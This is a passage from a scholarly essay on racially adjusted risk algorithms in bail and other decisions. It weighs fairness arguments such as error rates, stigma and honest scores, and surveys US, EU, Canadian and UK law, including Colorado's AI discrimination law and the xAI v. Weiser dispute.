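and this holds for defendants of every race. To get from there to equal error rates, Humerick needs the further claim that unequal rates wrong Black defendants as a group, which is Jorgensen's principle about concentrated risk. Even then, Mayson's objection has more force here than against Zhang. Equal error rates usually require different thresholds even if detention harms everyone equally, so the white defendant gets no explanation of why his case differs. A threshold based on harm at least offers him one.

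### The price of leaving a single threshold

A single threshold also prevents the most crime for any given number of detentions. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County would have raised violent crime by an estimated 7%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the effects of two other kinds of equality. They used the records of 3,377 defendants and counted arrests for violence within two years. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, and the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. "Low-risk" detainees are people whom the single threshold would have released.

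| Rule imposed | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a county with 1,000 defendants, 300 of them in jail, the first row means that 51 low-risk people take the places of 51 riskier ones. (Mayson cites the 7% rise in crime but pairs it with 17% low-risk detainees, a figure that belongs to the row above.)

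These estimates are good evidence against equalising rates while keeping the same number of people in jail. They are harder to apply to Zhang's proposal, because the court in the study jails someone else for each person it releases. If it frees a Black man with a 35% risk and jails a white man with a 20% risk instead, it can expect 0.15 more offences. Zhang's court would jail nobody in the Black man's place, so it can expect 0.35 more. The study therefore understates the crime that each extra release would add under Zhang's proposal.

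The two-year period also inflates the number of offences that pretrial detention could have prevented. Zhang puts such detention at between 5 and 200 days, so many of the arrests in the data would have happened after it ended. The percentages might still be roughly right for a shorter period, but nobody has shown that they are.

Added crime is a harm under any theory of equality, so a believer in substantive equality can't dismiss these figures as merely reflecting a preference for procedure. But the figures measure the harm a rule does, which doesn't settle whether the rule is justified. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves find it unclear which course is best in any given situation, since maximising safety alone produces stark racial disparities.

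### When fairness rules hurt the people they should protect

A rule that treats groups differently for the sake of fairness can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with diabetes screening, using health survey data on 18,000 American adults. They assume screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. At that cut-off, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

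Suppose a health authority wants to screen the same share of every group. To screen 85% of each, it has to lower the risk cut-off for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk then misses a test that would probably have helped, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk takes time off work for a test that isn't worth the trouble. Equalising the false negative rate has much the same effect, with cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Members of both groups are worse off, and Asian patients lose most because their risk is higher.

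The example is a strong argument against equalising a statistic without asking who benefits, but it does not apply easily to bail. A patient bears most of the burden of a test and also gets the benefit, so one cut-off can be best for everybody. A defendant gets no comparable benefit from being in jail. A higher cut-off frees him, and anyone he goes on to harm bears the loss. The example would therefore count against an affirmative threshold only if Black residents lost more from the added crime than they gained from the releases.

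Moving away from the most efficient rule can also reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues return to the example of free rides to court, this time with $10,000 to spend in an imaginary city where Black residents live further from the courthouse. Spending the money wherever it produces the most appearances gets 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Giving them half the rides gets 710 more people to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either choice is the only correct one. They distinguish people who value a fairness rule for its own sake from people who value it for its results, and point out that only the second group has a reason to drop the rule when it does harm. Zhang defends the affirmative tool by its results, so evidence that the tool does harm could defeat that defence.

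### Judging people one at a time

In a speech that Corbett-Davies and colleagues quote, former US Attorney General Eric Holder criticised risk tools, arguing that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice". On this view, a court should respond to what a defendant has done, not to his race. Race is also a crude sign of disadvantage, since some Black defendants are prosperous and some white defendants are poor.

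Taken strictly, Holder's principle rules out all risk tools, not just affirmative ones. A tool that counts youth against a 20-year-old does so because of what other 20-year-olds have done. Anyone who accepts such a tool has already given up judging defendants purely as individuals.

Ignoring race does not always make a decision fit the individual better. In the diabetes data, a model without race gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, which is too low for a test. But among Asian patients with that score, the actual rate is close to 2%. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, leaving race out would deny a worthwhile test to nearly 14% of Asian patients and give an unnecessary one to about 9% of white patients. Including race helps the doctor estimate this patient's risk more accurately, but that justifies using race only as evidence of risk. Zhang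 uses race to choose between people whose risk is the same, and accuracy can't justify that.

Humerick has a more promising reply, modelled on university admissions. Universities that used race as a "plus factor" were supposed to consider it alongside the rest of an applicant's life. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often a defendant has moved in the past year, whether he has a regular place to live, and whether friends or relatives have been victims of crime. Humerick notes that Black families are more likely to suffer the disruption these questions pick up, and that prison makes it worse. Under Humerick's proposal, the algorithm would therefore give such answers less weight for Black defendants. A Black man who had moved four times would gain more from this than one with a settled home, who would gain little.

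This is fairer than taking seven points off everyone's score, but a white man who had moved four times would still get no adjustment, although prison would disrupt his life too. An algorithm is also a poor substitute for an admissions officer, who can read about how race affected a particular applicant. Humerick says real admissions systems do not give race a fixed weight, but then proposes that designers adjust its weight in the algorithm as bias declines.

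Individual treatment is a weak objection from anyone who accepts risk tools at all. A stronger objection is that race is a crude measure of disadvantage. This should trouble believers in substantive equality most, since they have the most reason to want leniency to reach people who are actually disadvantaged. Using the neighbourhood's incarceration rate instead of race would answer most of this objection, and is compatible with Zhang's argument.

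### Who bears the added crime

Mayson warns that adjusting for race could increase the burden on Black communities, since the victims of any added violence would mostly be Black too. Mayson illustrates this in an appendix with Richard Berk's data on juveniles, in which 14% of Black juveniles and 4% of white ones were rearrested for violence. Mayson imagines a tool with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 80% for both races.

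| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested for violence | 140 | 40 |
| False positives | 86 | 96 |
| False negatives | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |

Black juveniles have slightly fewer false positives, but the tool misses so many more rearrests among them that they have over 50% more errors in total. If police also arrest twice as many Black juveniles as white ones, their community bears about three times as many errors.

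The appendix compares Black juveniles with white ones under a single rule. It shows that equal error rates can leave unequal burdens, as Zhang also believes. Showing that a more lenient threshold makes those burdens worse would require comparing a Black community before and after an adjustment, which the appendix does not do. Mayson claims only that a more lenient threshold might make them worse.

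Mayson's measure of burden can still be used to test Zhang's proposal. It subtracts the crimes that detention averts from the total number of errors, which gives a net burden of 170 for the Black juveniles and 120 for the white ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 Black defendants, raising the threshold from 30% to 40% cut the number of errors from 290 to 230. But it also cut the number of offences averted from 125 to 55, so the net burden rose from 165 to 175, leaving the community slightly worse off by this measure.

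The result depends on a hidden weighting. The measure counts an offence by someone the court released twice, as an error and as a crime that detention failed to prevent, but counts a needless detention only once. With that weighting, releasing someone adds to the net harm if his risk is above a third, and the defendants in the example had a risk of 35%. If the two harms count equally, the more lenient threshold is clearly better. Neither weighting is obviously right, and the people best placed to choose are those who would live with both the detentions and the crime. Zhang leaves the trade-off to democratic decisions in each jurisdiction, but most voters in a large county may live far from the affected neighbourhoods and experience neither harm.

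Zhang's main reply is that most of the added offences would be minor, and that leniency should stop before crime makes a neighbourhood feel unsafe. But Anderson guarantees basic capabilities to each person, and a woman whom a released man assaults has lost something basic even if her neighbourhood is as safe as before on average. Zhang also says that relational equality concerns individuals and that communities matter because of what happens to the people in them, so average safety can't settle the matter. In Zhang's defence, every court that releases anyone accepts some such risk, and a defendant who hasn't been convicted has a strong claim to his liberty. But the woman also has a claim under the same theory, which doesn't establish whose claim should take priority.

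This objection does not depend on formal equality, and it is probably the most serious one for someone who accepts Zhang's premises. It will remain unresolved until researchers measure both the harm of detention and the harm of crime in the same neighbourhoods.

### Honest scores

Mayson also objects that adjusted scores mislead the people who use them. Mayson's standard of "predictive honesty" requires that people with the same risk get the same score, that a given score means the same average risk for each race, and that the tool ranks people equally well within each race.

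In the appendix's example, a tool with equal error rates marks 114 of the 1,000 Black juveniles as likely to be rearrested for violence, and 28 of those 114 are rearrested. It marks 104 of the white juveniles, and 8 of those are rearrested. So the same label means a 25% chance of rearrest for a Black juvenile and an 8% chance for a white one. A judge who took the label at face value would think the two equally dangerous, and might lock up white juveniles who pose little risk.

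Humerick cites a survey by Garrett and Monahan in which half of Virginia's state judges relied on the state's risk tool as much as on their own experience when sentencing. If judges learned that someone had altered the scores, they might stop trusting them and fall back on their own estimates, which Mayson thinks are likely to be less accurate, harder to inspect and more racially unequal. The adjustment could then leave Black defendants worse off.

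Mayson is almost as sceptical of adjustments that only correct for biased policing, because hardly anyone knows how much arrests overstate Black offending. Mayson would prefer courts to stop predicting things their data can't show. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did something similar when it decided that its predictions of violence were not accurate enough to give to judges.

Zhang replies that an accurate tool mirrors and magnifies present injustice, so a fairer future requires results that are inaccurate by today's standards. Lima and colleagues attribute a similar view to supporters of affirmative algorithms in general, who think that merely fair algorithms obscure the injustice behind their results. Mayson also compares prediction to a mirror, but argues that distorting the reflection hides the inequality without reducing it.

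Mayson's objection to altering the score seems right, but a separate threshold for Black defendants would release the same people without altering it. Mayson asks for a frank debate about whether the racial impact of predicting crime outweighs its benefits, and publishing the threshold would encourage that debate. The honesty objection therefore counts against altering the score, but not against affirmative algorithms in general. It applies equally to Humerick's proposal to change the weights inside the algorithm. Believers in formal equality and believers in substantive equality have the same reason to accept the objection.

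### Leniency as a stigma

Publishing the threshold creates a different problem. If a court announces that it will tolerate more risk from Black defendants, the public may take this as official confirmation that Black people are dangerous. Most research on fair machine learning would miss this harm because, as Kong (2025) observes in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, it implicitly treats equality as a matter of how goods and opportunities are distributed. That approach would count leniency simply as a benefit, but on Anderson's theory a benefit can also be insulting.

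Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take this kind of harm seriously even in medicine. They accept that using race makes estimates of diabetes risk more accurate, but warn that it may encourage a belief in inherent differences between races and harm patients who already distrust the health system. Mayson fears that sorting defendants by race could cause deep resentment. Such sorting would also involve a stereotype about crime, which is far more damaging than one about diabetes.

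People could take the rule to mean that courts expect less of Black citizens, and Zhang's footnote suggesting that Black Americans may have no duty to refrain from shoplifting would encourage that reading. They could also take it to mean that crime matters less when the victims are Black. Anderson's defence of affirmative action in hiring does little to answer this objection. A Black employee who does the job well weakens colleagues' prejudices every day, but hardly anyone notices a released defendant who stays out of trouble, while one who kills somebody will be in the news.

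The best reply is Zhang's point that detention also stigmatises both the defendant and Black people in general. Detention severely damages the defendant's reputation, whereas a lenient rule might slightly damage the reputation of every Black American, the great majority of whom will never appear in a bail court. Zhang offers no evidence about the lenient rule's effect, and it is hard to guess which harm is larger. The court's stated reason, that "jail does more damage where many people are already gone", helps somewhat because it does not imply that anyone is inferior, but many people will hear about the rule without hearing the reason.

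Zhang cannot answer this objection by rejecting formal equality, because the objection rests on relational equality. Hiding the adjustment would avoid the stigma, but it would mislead judges and the public. A threshold based on a neighbourhood's incarceration rate would be better, since a court could publish it without mentioning race. Residents might still resent the label "high-incarceration neighbourhood", but the label would describe what the courts have done there and would apply to white residents as well.

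## What the law allows

An American court that used a more lenient threshold for Black defendants would probably lose a legal challenge. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution requires states to give everyone "the equal protection of the laws", and the Supreme Court has interpreted this as a near-ban on classifying people by race, even to help a disadvantaged group. Canadian judges start from almost the opposite assumption, and European law falls between the two.

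### Strict scrutiny and the Harvard ruling

When an American government treats people differently by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, a test that most policies fail. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored, which means roughly that no milder measure would serve that interest.

The legal test is just as strict when a rule that uses race is well intended. Seattle used race as a tiebreaker when too many pupils wanted the same school, to bring each school closer to the district's overall racial mix. Ho and Xiang recount that the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2007, and that the majority doubted anyone can reliably tell helpful racial sorting from harmful sorting.

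Universities had a partial exception for a while. In 2003 the Court rejected the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, but allowed its law school to weigh race loosely as part of a whole application. Ho and Xiang saw that these rulings were a problem for algorithms, because software can only give race a weight that somebody could write down.

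In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court nearly eliminated the exception. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, found that the admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina had no measurable goals or end date, used race against some applicants, and relied on stereotypes. A university may still give an applicant credit for qualities such as courage in the face of discrimination, but not for being Black. The majority mentioned two interests that had justified using race outside universities: remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

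### Testing the lower score

Suppose a county makes the seven-point adjustment from the opening example, and the white man who stays in jail sues.

The county could not get the case dismissed by arguing that the white man has lost nothing, since the conventional tool would have detained him too. In a 1993 case about city contracts, the Supreme Court held that the unequal treatment is itself the injury, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that he would otherwise have won the contract.

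The county might next argue that race is only one input among many. Ho and Xiang think a court would be highly unlikely to accept this, because Michigan also considered grades, test scores, essays and much else. Giving a human judge the final say would not help either, because a judge who quietly gave race some weight would still be using race, even if this were harder to detect than in an explicit formula.

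Strict scrutiny therefore applies, and the county needs a compelling interest. Zhang's reason is that an unjust society makes detention more damaging in Black communities. Justice Lewis Powell rejected a similar reason in 1978, when a California medical school wanted to make up for discrimination it had not committed. He called discrimination by society at large "an amorphous concept of injury". The interest in prison safety doesn't apply either, because the county is trying to release people, not prevent a riot. The remaining interest is in remedying the county's own unlawful discrimination, but Zhang's argument does not depend on proof of any.

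If a judge accepted the interest, the tool would do better than Harvard on some parts of narrow tailoring. A county that had measured the harm of detention could use that measurement to set the size of the adjustment, and end the adjustment when incarceration fell below a stated level. But the tool would treat every Black defendant as if he came from a neighbourhood with many residents in jail, and the majority would probably call that a stereotype. The county could instead have used the neighbourhood's incarceration rate, raised the cut-off for everyone or sent text reminders. With so many alternatives that ignore race, the county would find it very hard to show that the racial adjustment was necessary.

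Greater accuracy would not make a racial adjustment lawful either. Ho and Xiang describe a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy beer. Police had arrested 2% of young men for drink-driving and 0.18% of young women, but the Supreme Court found this elevenfold difference too weak a reason to treat the sexes differently. It later barred employers from charging women more for pensions, although women live longer on average. Courts apply a stricter test to race than to sex, so a county that added race to its model purely to correct for biased arrest records would also run a serious legal risk.

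In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved the state's separate risk tools for men and women because a single tool would overestimate women's risk. But the defendant had argued only that the tools denied him due process, and Ho and Xiang note that the court hinted an equal-protection claim might have gone differently.

American constitutional law also does little for a Black defendant who objects to the *unadjusted* tool, because he would have to prove that officials meant to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study in which Georgia defendants were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was valid and still upheld McCleskey's death sentence. A county can therefore keep a tool that detains far more Black defendants, provided it did not choose the tool for that reason,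 but it can hardly use race to narrow the gap.

### Remedying an institution's own discrimination

Ho and Xiang looked to cases about government contracts for a legal way to adjust algorithms in favour of marginalised groups. In these cases, courts have allowed numerical racial preferences if the government has a "strong basis in evidence" that they are needed to remedy discrimination it took part in. For example, an agency could treat a minority-owned firm's bid as slightly lower than it was, or aim to place 5% of its contracts with such firms. To justify this, the agency would commission a disparity study, which compares minority firms' share of the contracts with their share of the firms able to do the work.

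Ho and Xiang use Michigan's 20 points to show how this could set the size of an adjustment. If the university could show that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have an empirical reason to give them 20 points. Ho and Xiang think this approach would also encourage institutions to investigate their own conduct, whereas the university cases encouraged them to keep their methods vague.

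The source of a gap can also change the remedy. Ho and Xiang ask why women in Wisconsin had lower reconviction rates. If women committed fewer crimes, separate tools for women and men make sense. If courts had been lenient with women who did the same things as men, a separate tool for women would build that leniency into future scores, while a single tool would partly undo it.

A county could apply the method to bail. An audit might show that, over ten years, its judges detained Black defendants once their risk reached 35% but white defendants only at 40%, and that the resulting records raised Black defendants' scores by three points. The county would then have grounds for subtracting three points. It would have no such grounds for subtracting the other four of the seven points, because that would not make up for anything the court did wrong.

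Even the three points would be hard to prove, because much of the bias in a defendant's record comes from the police rather than the court. Ho and Xiang point to a 1989 contracting case in which the Supreme Court suggested that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in discrimination by others. A court that had relied on biased arrests for years might qualify, though nobody has tested this. Ho and Xiang accept that their approach would leave many wrongs without a remedy because responsibility is hard to trace.

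The 2023 ruling left this route open in principle. The majority kept the interest in remedying discrimination but described it narrowly, as covering identified violations of the Constitution or a statute. A disparity study may show that minority firms won too few contracts without showing who broke which law. Contracting programmes have fared badly since. In July 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minorities are socially disadvantaged, and in October 2025 the Department of Transportation dropped a similar presumption from its own programme. Ho and Xiang had warned in 2020 that the doctrine was unstable. Their route now looks usable only by an institution with unusually good evidence that it broke the law itself.

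A judge might still ask why a county did not simply stop discriminating. In 2019, for example, Harris County settled a federal lawsuit over its misdemeanour bail system by agreeing to release most misdemeanour defendants without money bail, whatever their race.

### Design choices that are not discrimination

Kim thinks the first question about a race-aware design should be whether it discriminates against anyone, whereas Ho and Xiang start by asking whether it can be justified as affirmative action. American law does not require officials to be unaware of race. Governments collect racial statistics, and police circulate suspect descriptions that mention race. Courts have also allowed employers to seek a more diverse set of applicants. Strict scrutiny applies only when a decision maker classifies people by race in deciding how to treat them.

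Kim's argument depends on the fact that designers must choose the data, the outcome to predict and the features to include, and that no set of choices is uniquely correct. Suppose a county tests two bail tools that are both right in 70% of cases. The first recommends detaining 40% of Black defendants and the second 34%. Neither tool takes race as an input, but the county picks the second partly because it recommends detaining fewer Black defendants. A white man whom only the second tool marks high risk may feel that he was denied release because of a racial preference. Kim would reply that he was never entitled to be assessed with the first tool.

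On this view, designers may fix unrepresentative data or redefine the problem without triggering strict scrutiny, even if racial inequality prompted them to look. For example, they could switch from predicting any arrest to predicting violent arrests. Kim accepts that some other strategies are probably illegal and that the law is unclear on others, including some uses of race when making a prediction.

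Zhang's proposal falls on the wrong side of this line. The tool first gives both men a score of 45% and then subtracts seven points from one because he is Black, so the white man can point to a baseline. Kim also considers the language of affirmative action particularly ill-suited to criminal justice, because courts impose punishment rather than hand out opportunities, and Black people are over-represented among those punished. That is a good reason not to describe every correction as a favour, but it is unlikely to change the test, since equal protection covers burdens as well as benefits.

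Most of Kim's argument survives the 2023 ruling, which was about choosing between applicants by race, not designing a neutral test. An older case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), is a bigger obstacle. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well. Ho and Xiang suggest that the Court ruled this way because those firefighters had spent months preparing, and point out that it did not object to the steps the exam's designers took beforehand to avoid bias. A county would therefore be safer comparing tools before it adopts one than replacing a tool after seeing who is detained.

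A threshold based on the neighbourhood's incarceration rate also has a reasonable chance of surviving in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an admissions plan at a selective Virginia high school that reserved places for the top pupils of each local middle school. Critics said that the plan was meant to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But Ho and Xiang warn that judges may treat a stand-in for race as affirmative action if they think it was chosen because of race, and Justice Department guidance of July 2025 takes the same position on neutral criteria chosen as proxies. The county would need to show that it wanted to limit the damage detention does to neighbourhoods. If its officials had written that they wanted to release more Black defendants, a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny.

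### Private employers and lenders

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, but federal statutes impose similar limits on businesses. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or use different cut-offs for different races. An employer who gave Black applicants a few extra points on an automated test would break the law, even if the aim was the kind of integration Anderson defends. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars lenders from basing decisions on race.

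The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary preferences by employers. According to Ho and Xiang, the workforce must have a "manifest imbalance", and the plan must be temporary and must not unduly harm other workers. The Court has not overruled the decisions that allowed these preferences. But in June 2025 it held unanimously that white, male or heterosexual workers who allege discrimination do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else, so employers have more reason to expect a challenge.

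### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, disparate-impact rules were the main legal pressure on designers to look for racial gaps. Like Europe's ban on indirect discrimination, they cover neutral-looking policies with unequal and unjustified effects, even if nobody intended harm. These rules gave employers a reason to choose the fairer of two equally good tests, but never required a lower passing score for Black applicants.

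In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as the law permits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own.

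The December repeal matters most for courts, because many of them take federal grants. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under those rules, so only the government could use them to challenge a risk tool with unequal effects. The Justice Department has now given up that power. Congress has not changed the employment statute, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim against an employer. The Supreme Court has also recognised such claims in housing. An agency cannot abolish either kind of claim by changing its rules.

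### The Colorado dispute

Colorado tried to put similar duties on businesses that use AI. Its May 2024 law, the first comprehensive state law on AI, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The term covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

Under the wording in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), using a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. An employer could have used software to find promising Black candidates who would not otherwise have applied. The exemption probably did not allow the employer to score those candidates more generously afterwards, since widening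 a pool is different from choosing from it.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a summary and docket of the case, lists six constitutional claims, including that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on racial justice, and that the exemption wrote discrimination into law. The federal government joined on xAI's side on 24 April. A presidential order of December 2025 had criticised the Colorado law and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

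The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection claims against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. The first is that the law compelled discrimination, because a company that must prevent unequal effects will monitor its results by race and adjust its system until the gaps close. The department regards this as racial sorting ordered by the state. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports the department's complaint that companies could be liable based on "statistics alone". The second claim is that Colorado discriminated by excusing companies that used race to increase diversity while punishing those that used it for other reasons.

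The first claim has wider implications because it could undermine disparate-impact laws everywhere. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same worry in *Ricci*, writing that such laws put a "racial thumb on the scales". The natural reply is Kim's argument that a company can often close a gap without choosing anyone by race, by dropping a useless requirement or improving its data. If a company could comply in those ways, the state did not compel it to discriminate. But where the gap reflects a real difference produced by an unequal society, those methods may not be enough, and the department's argument is stronger. A judge could have read the exemption narrowly, as covering only the kind of recruitment that courts already accept.

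No judge has decided either claim. Colorado did not oppose the federal government's entry into the case, and on 27 April the court approved a pause that both sides wanted. According to the docket, the Attorney General may not begin enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, against conduct that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final rules.

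The legislature then passed a replacement on 12 May that removed most of what the two sides were fighting over, and the governor signed it two days later. Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes the change as a move away from algorithmic discrimination towards notice and disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a business to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and lets them ask for a human to review a decision that goes against them. The bill as introduced contains no definition of algorithmic discrimination and no exemption for diversity. Its list of covered decisions runs from education to public benefits but omits criminal courts, so a bail tool would fall outside it.

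Companies can still be liable for discrimination under older state laws. The replacement law that the Colorado General Assembly enacted divides fault between the developer and the business using the system, and the developer is not liable if the business used the system in a way the developer did not intend. An employer that bought a hiring tool and added its own racial adjustment would therefore probably face any lawsuit alone.

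The 2024 law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so nobody relied on the exemption. The lawsuit is still open, but *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that the replacement may leave xAI with little or nothing to challenge. The Colorado Department of Law held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October 2026, the date set in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). By mid-November the docket showed no request for an injunction. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the Attorney General's deadline for the main rules. If the Attorney General meets that deadline, xAI will have to act by the end of January.

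Businesses remain nervous. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the Attorney General has only promised informally to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In July, two months after the old law was repealed, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still singled it out.

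### Positive action in the European Union

European law explicitly allows positive action, the European term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group. The limits come mainly from four rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on women in public employment.

| Ruling | The rule in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Bremen automatically preferred an equally qualified woman where women held under half the posts | Unlawful |
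| *Marschall* (1997) | North Rhine-Westphalia did the same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Hesse set flexible targets and reserved at least half of certain training places for women | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Swedish universities had to appoint a qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better one, unless the gap was too great | Unlawful |

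An employer may thus use sex to decide between candidates of roughly equal merit, but only if someone also looks at each candidate's circumstances. An algorithm that always broke ties in favour of women would have the same flaw as Bremen's rule. Adding a human reviewer who could decide in favour of a particular man would bring it closer to the rule in *Marschall*. A fixed bonus would be riskier, because it could lift a clearly weaker candidate over a stronger one, as the Swedish rule did.

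If this test applied to bail, Zhang's adjustment would do well in the opening example, where the two men have the same score and race only breaks the tie. But the seven-point adjustment would also put a Black man with a 46% risk below a 40% cut-off while a white man with a 41% risk stayed above it, which looks more like *Abrahamsson*.

Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness measures never need to pass this test. Because positive action is an exception to equal treatment, the Court reads it narrowly, and a company that accepts that label for its measure takes on a heavy burden. They think people apply the label too readily, on the assumption that the unadjusted system was neutral. If the system puts women or minorities at an unjustified disadvantage, a company that changes it is obeying the ban on indirect discrimination. They would also give companies a positive duty to prevent such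 harm, instead of waiting for someone to complain.

Kim makes much the same argument about American law, but the argument has had more success in Europe. In its 2023 opinion on the dating app Breeze, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated the app's matching system as a likely source of indirect discrimination. The app learned from users' past choices, so if users liked dark-skinned people less often, it would show those people to fewer potential partners. The Institute left Breeze to choose the remedy. Its opinions are not binding, and this one concerned a company that wanted to make the change. The opinion also supports correcting only a disadvantage that the system itself was adding to. Zhang would keep adjusting decisions after that disadvantage had gone, and would probably need the positive-action exception.

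None of these rules applies to bail hearings. The EU directive on race covers work, education, social protection and services such as housing, but not criminal justice. Most criminal defendants would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights, under which states may sometimes treat groups differently to correct factual inequality. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, upheld a Russian law that exempted women, but not men, from life imprisonment. Adjustments for race are harder to defend, because the same court has said that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. That wording leaves little room for giving two men different scores only because of their race.

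The EU's AI Act is a separate obstacle because it prohibits using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that helps a judge assess a defendant's actual record may fall outside the ban, but a European court would have to settle that before considering whose score to lower.

### Canada's ameliorative programmes

Section 15(1) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality without discrimination, and section 15(2) adds that this does not rule out programmes meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups, including groups disadvantaged by race. In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), the government had given three Indigenous communities the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours. Commercial fishers, most of them not Indigenous, complained of racial discrimination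 and lost. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a government need only show that its programme has a genuine ameliorative purpose and targets a disadvantaged group. The government does not have to prove that it caused the disadvantage, a requirement that Zhang's proposal would not meet in the United States.

Since December 2019, Canada's Criminal Code has required police officers and judges making bail decisions to give "particular attention" to the circumstances of Indigenous defendants. They must do the same for defendants from vulnerable groups that are over-represented in the criminal justice system and find it harder to get bail. This second category includes many Black defendants, though the Code does not name them. The rule sets no fixed discount, so a judge must consider how the disadvantage affects the particular defendant, and a prosperous man with a stable home might gain nothing.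 This makes the rule fairer to individuals than taking seven points off every score, but less predictable. It also depends on judges, who may not apply it vigorously.

Canada's leading case on risk tools concerned accuracy. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the prison service used psychological and risk tests that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. In 2018 the Supreme Court agreed that the service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information, but rejected his Charter claims. So Canadian law requires officials to check whether a tool works for a disadvantaged group. Section 15(2) of the Charter would let them go further and favour that group, but doesn't require it.

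### The British dispute over pre-sentence reports

In England and Wales, a much milder measure caused a political crisis. Before sentencing, a judge may ask a probation officer for a report on the offender's life, which can reveal reasons not to send them to prison. In March 2025 the Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a list of groups of offenders for whom a report would normally be necessary. It included young adults, women, pregnant offenders and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

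The guideline did not reduce anyone's sentence, and judges could still order a report for a white man who was not on the list. Supporters saw it as a way to give judges better information about groups who tended to receive harsher sentences. The opposition's justice spokesman, Robert Jenrick, called it "two-tier" justice, and the Labour justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also objected, saying that access to a report should not depend on race. The Council at first refused to change the guideline, then suspended it the day before it was due to take effect. In June 2025 Parliament passed a law barring sentencing guidelines on these reports from referring to personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background.

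The critics had a point, because a report can make the difference between prison and a community sentence, and a poor white offender may need one just as much. Parliament could have met that objection by requiring reports for everyone at risk of prison, at greater cost, but it only banned the racial criterion. Judges can still order a report whenever an offender's own circumstances call for one.

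## What the public thinks of affirmative algorithms

Lima and colleagues tested opinion on affirmative algorithms directly, in two experiments with 1,193 Americans. In both, participants preferred algorithms that treat all groups alike. The British dispute over pre-sentence reports showed how politicians react to a mild racial preference in criminal justice, but it is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

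### Hiring and bail

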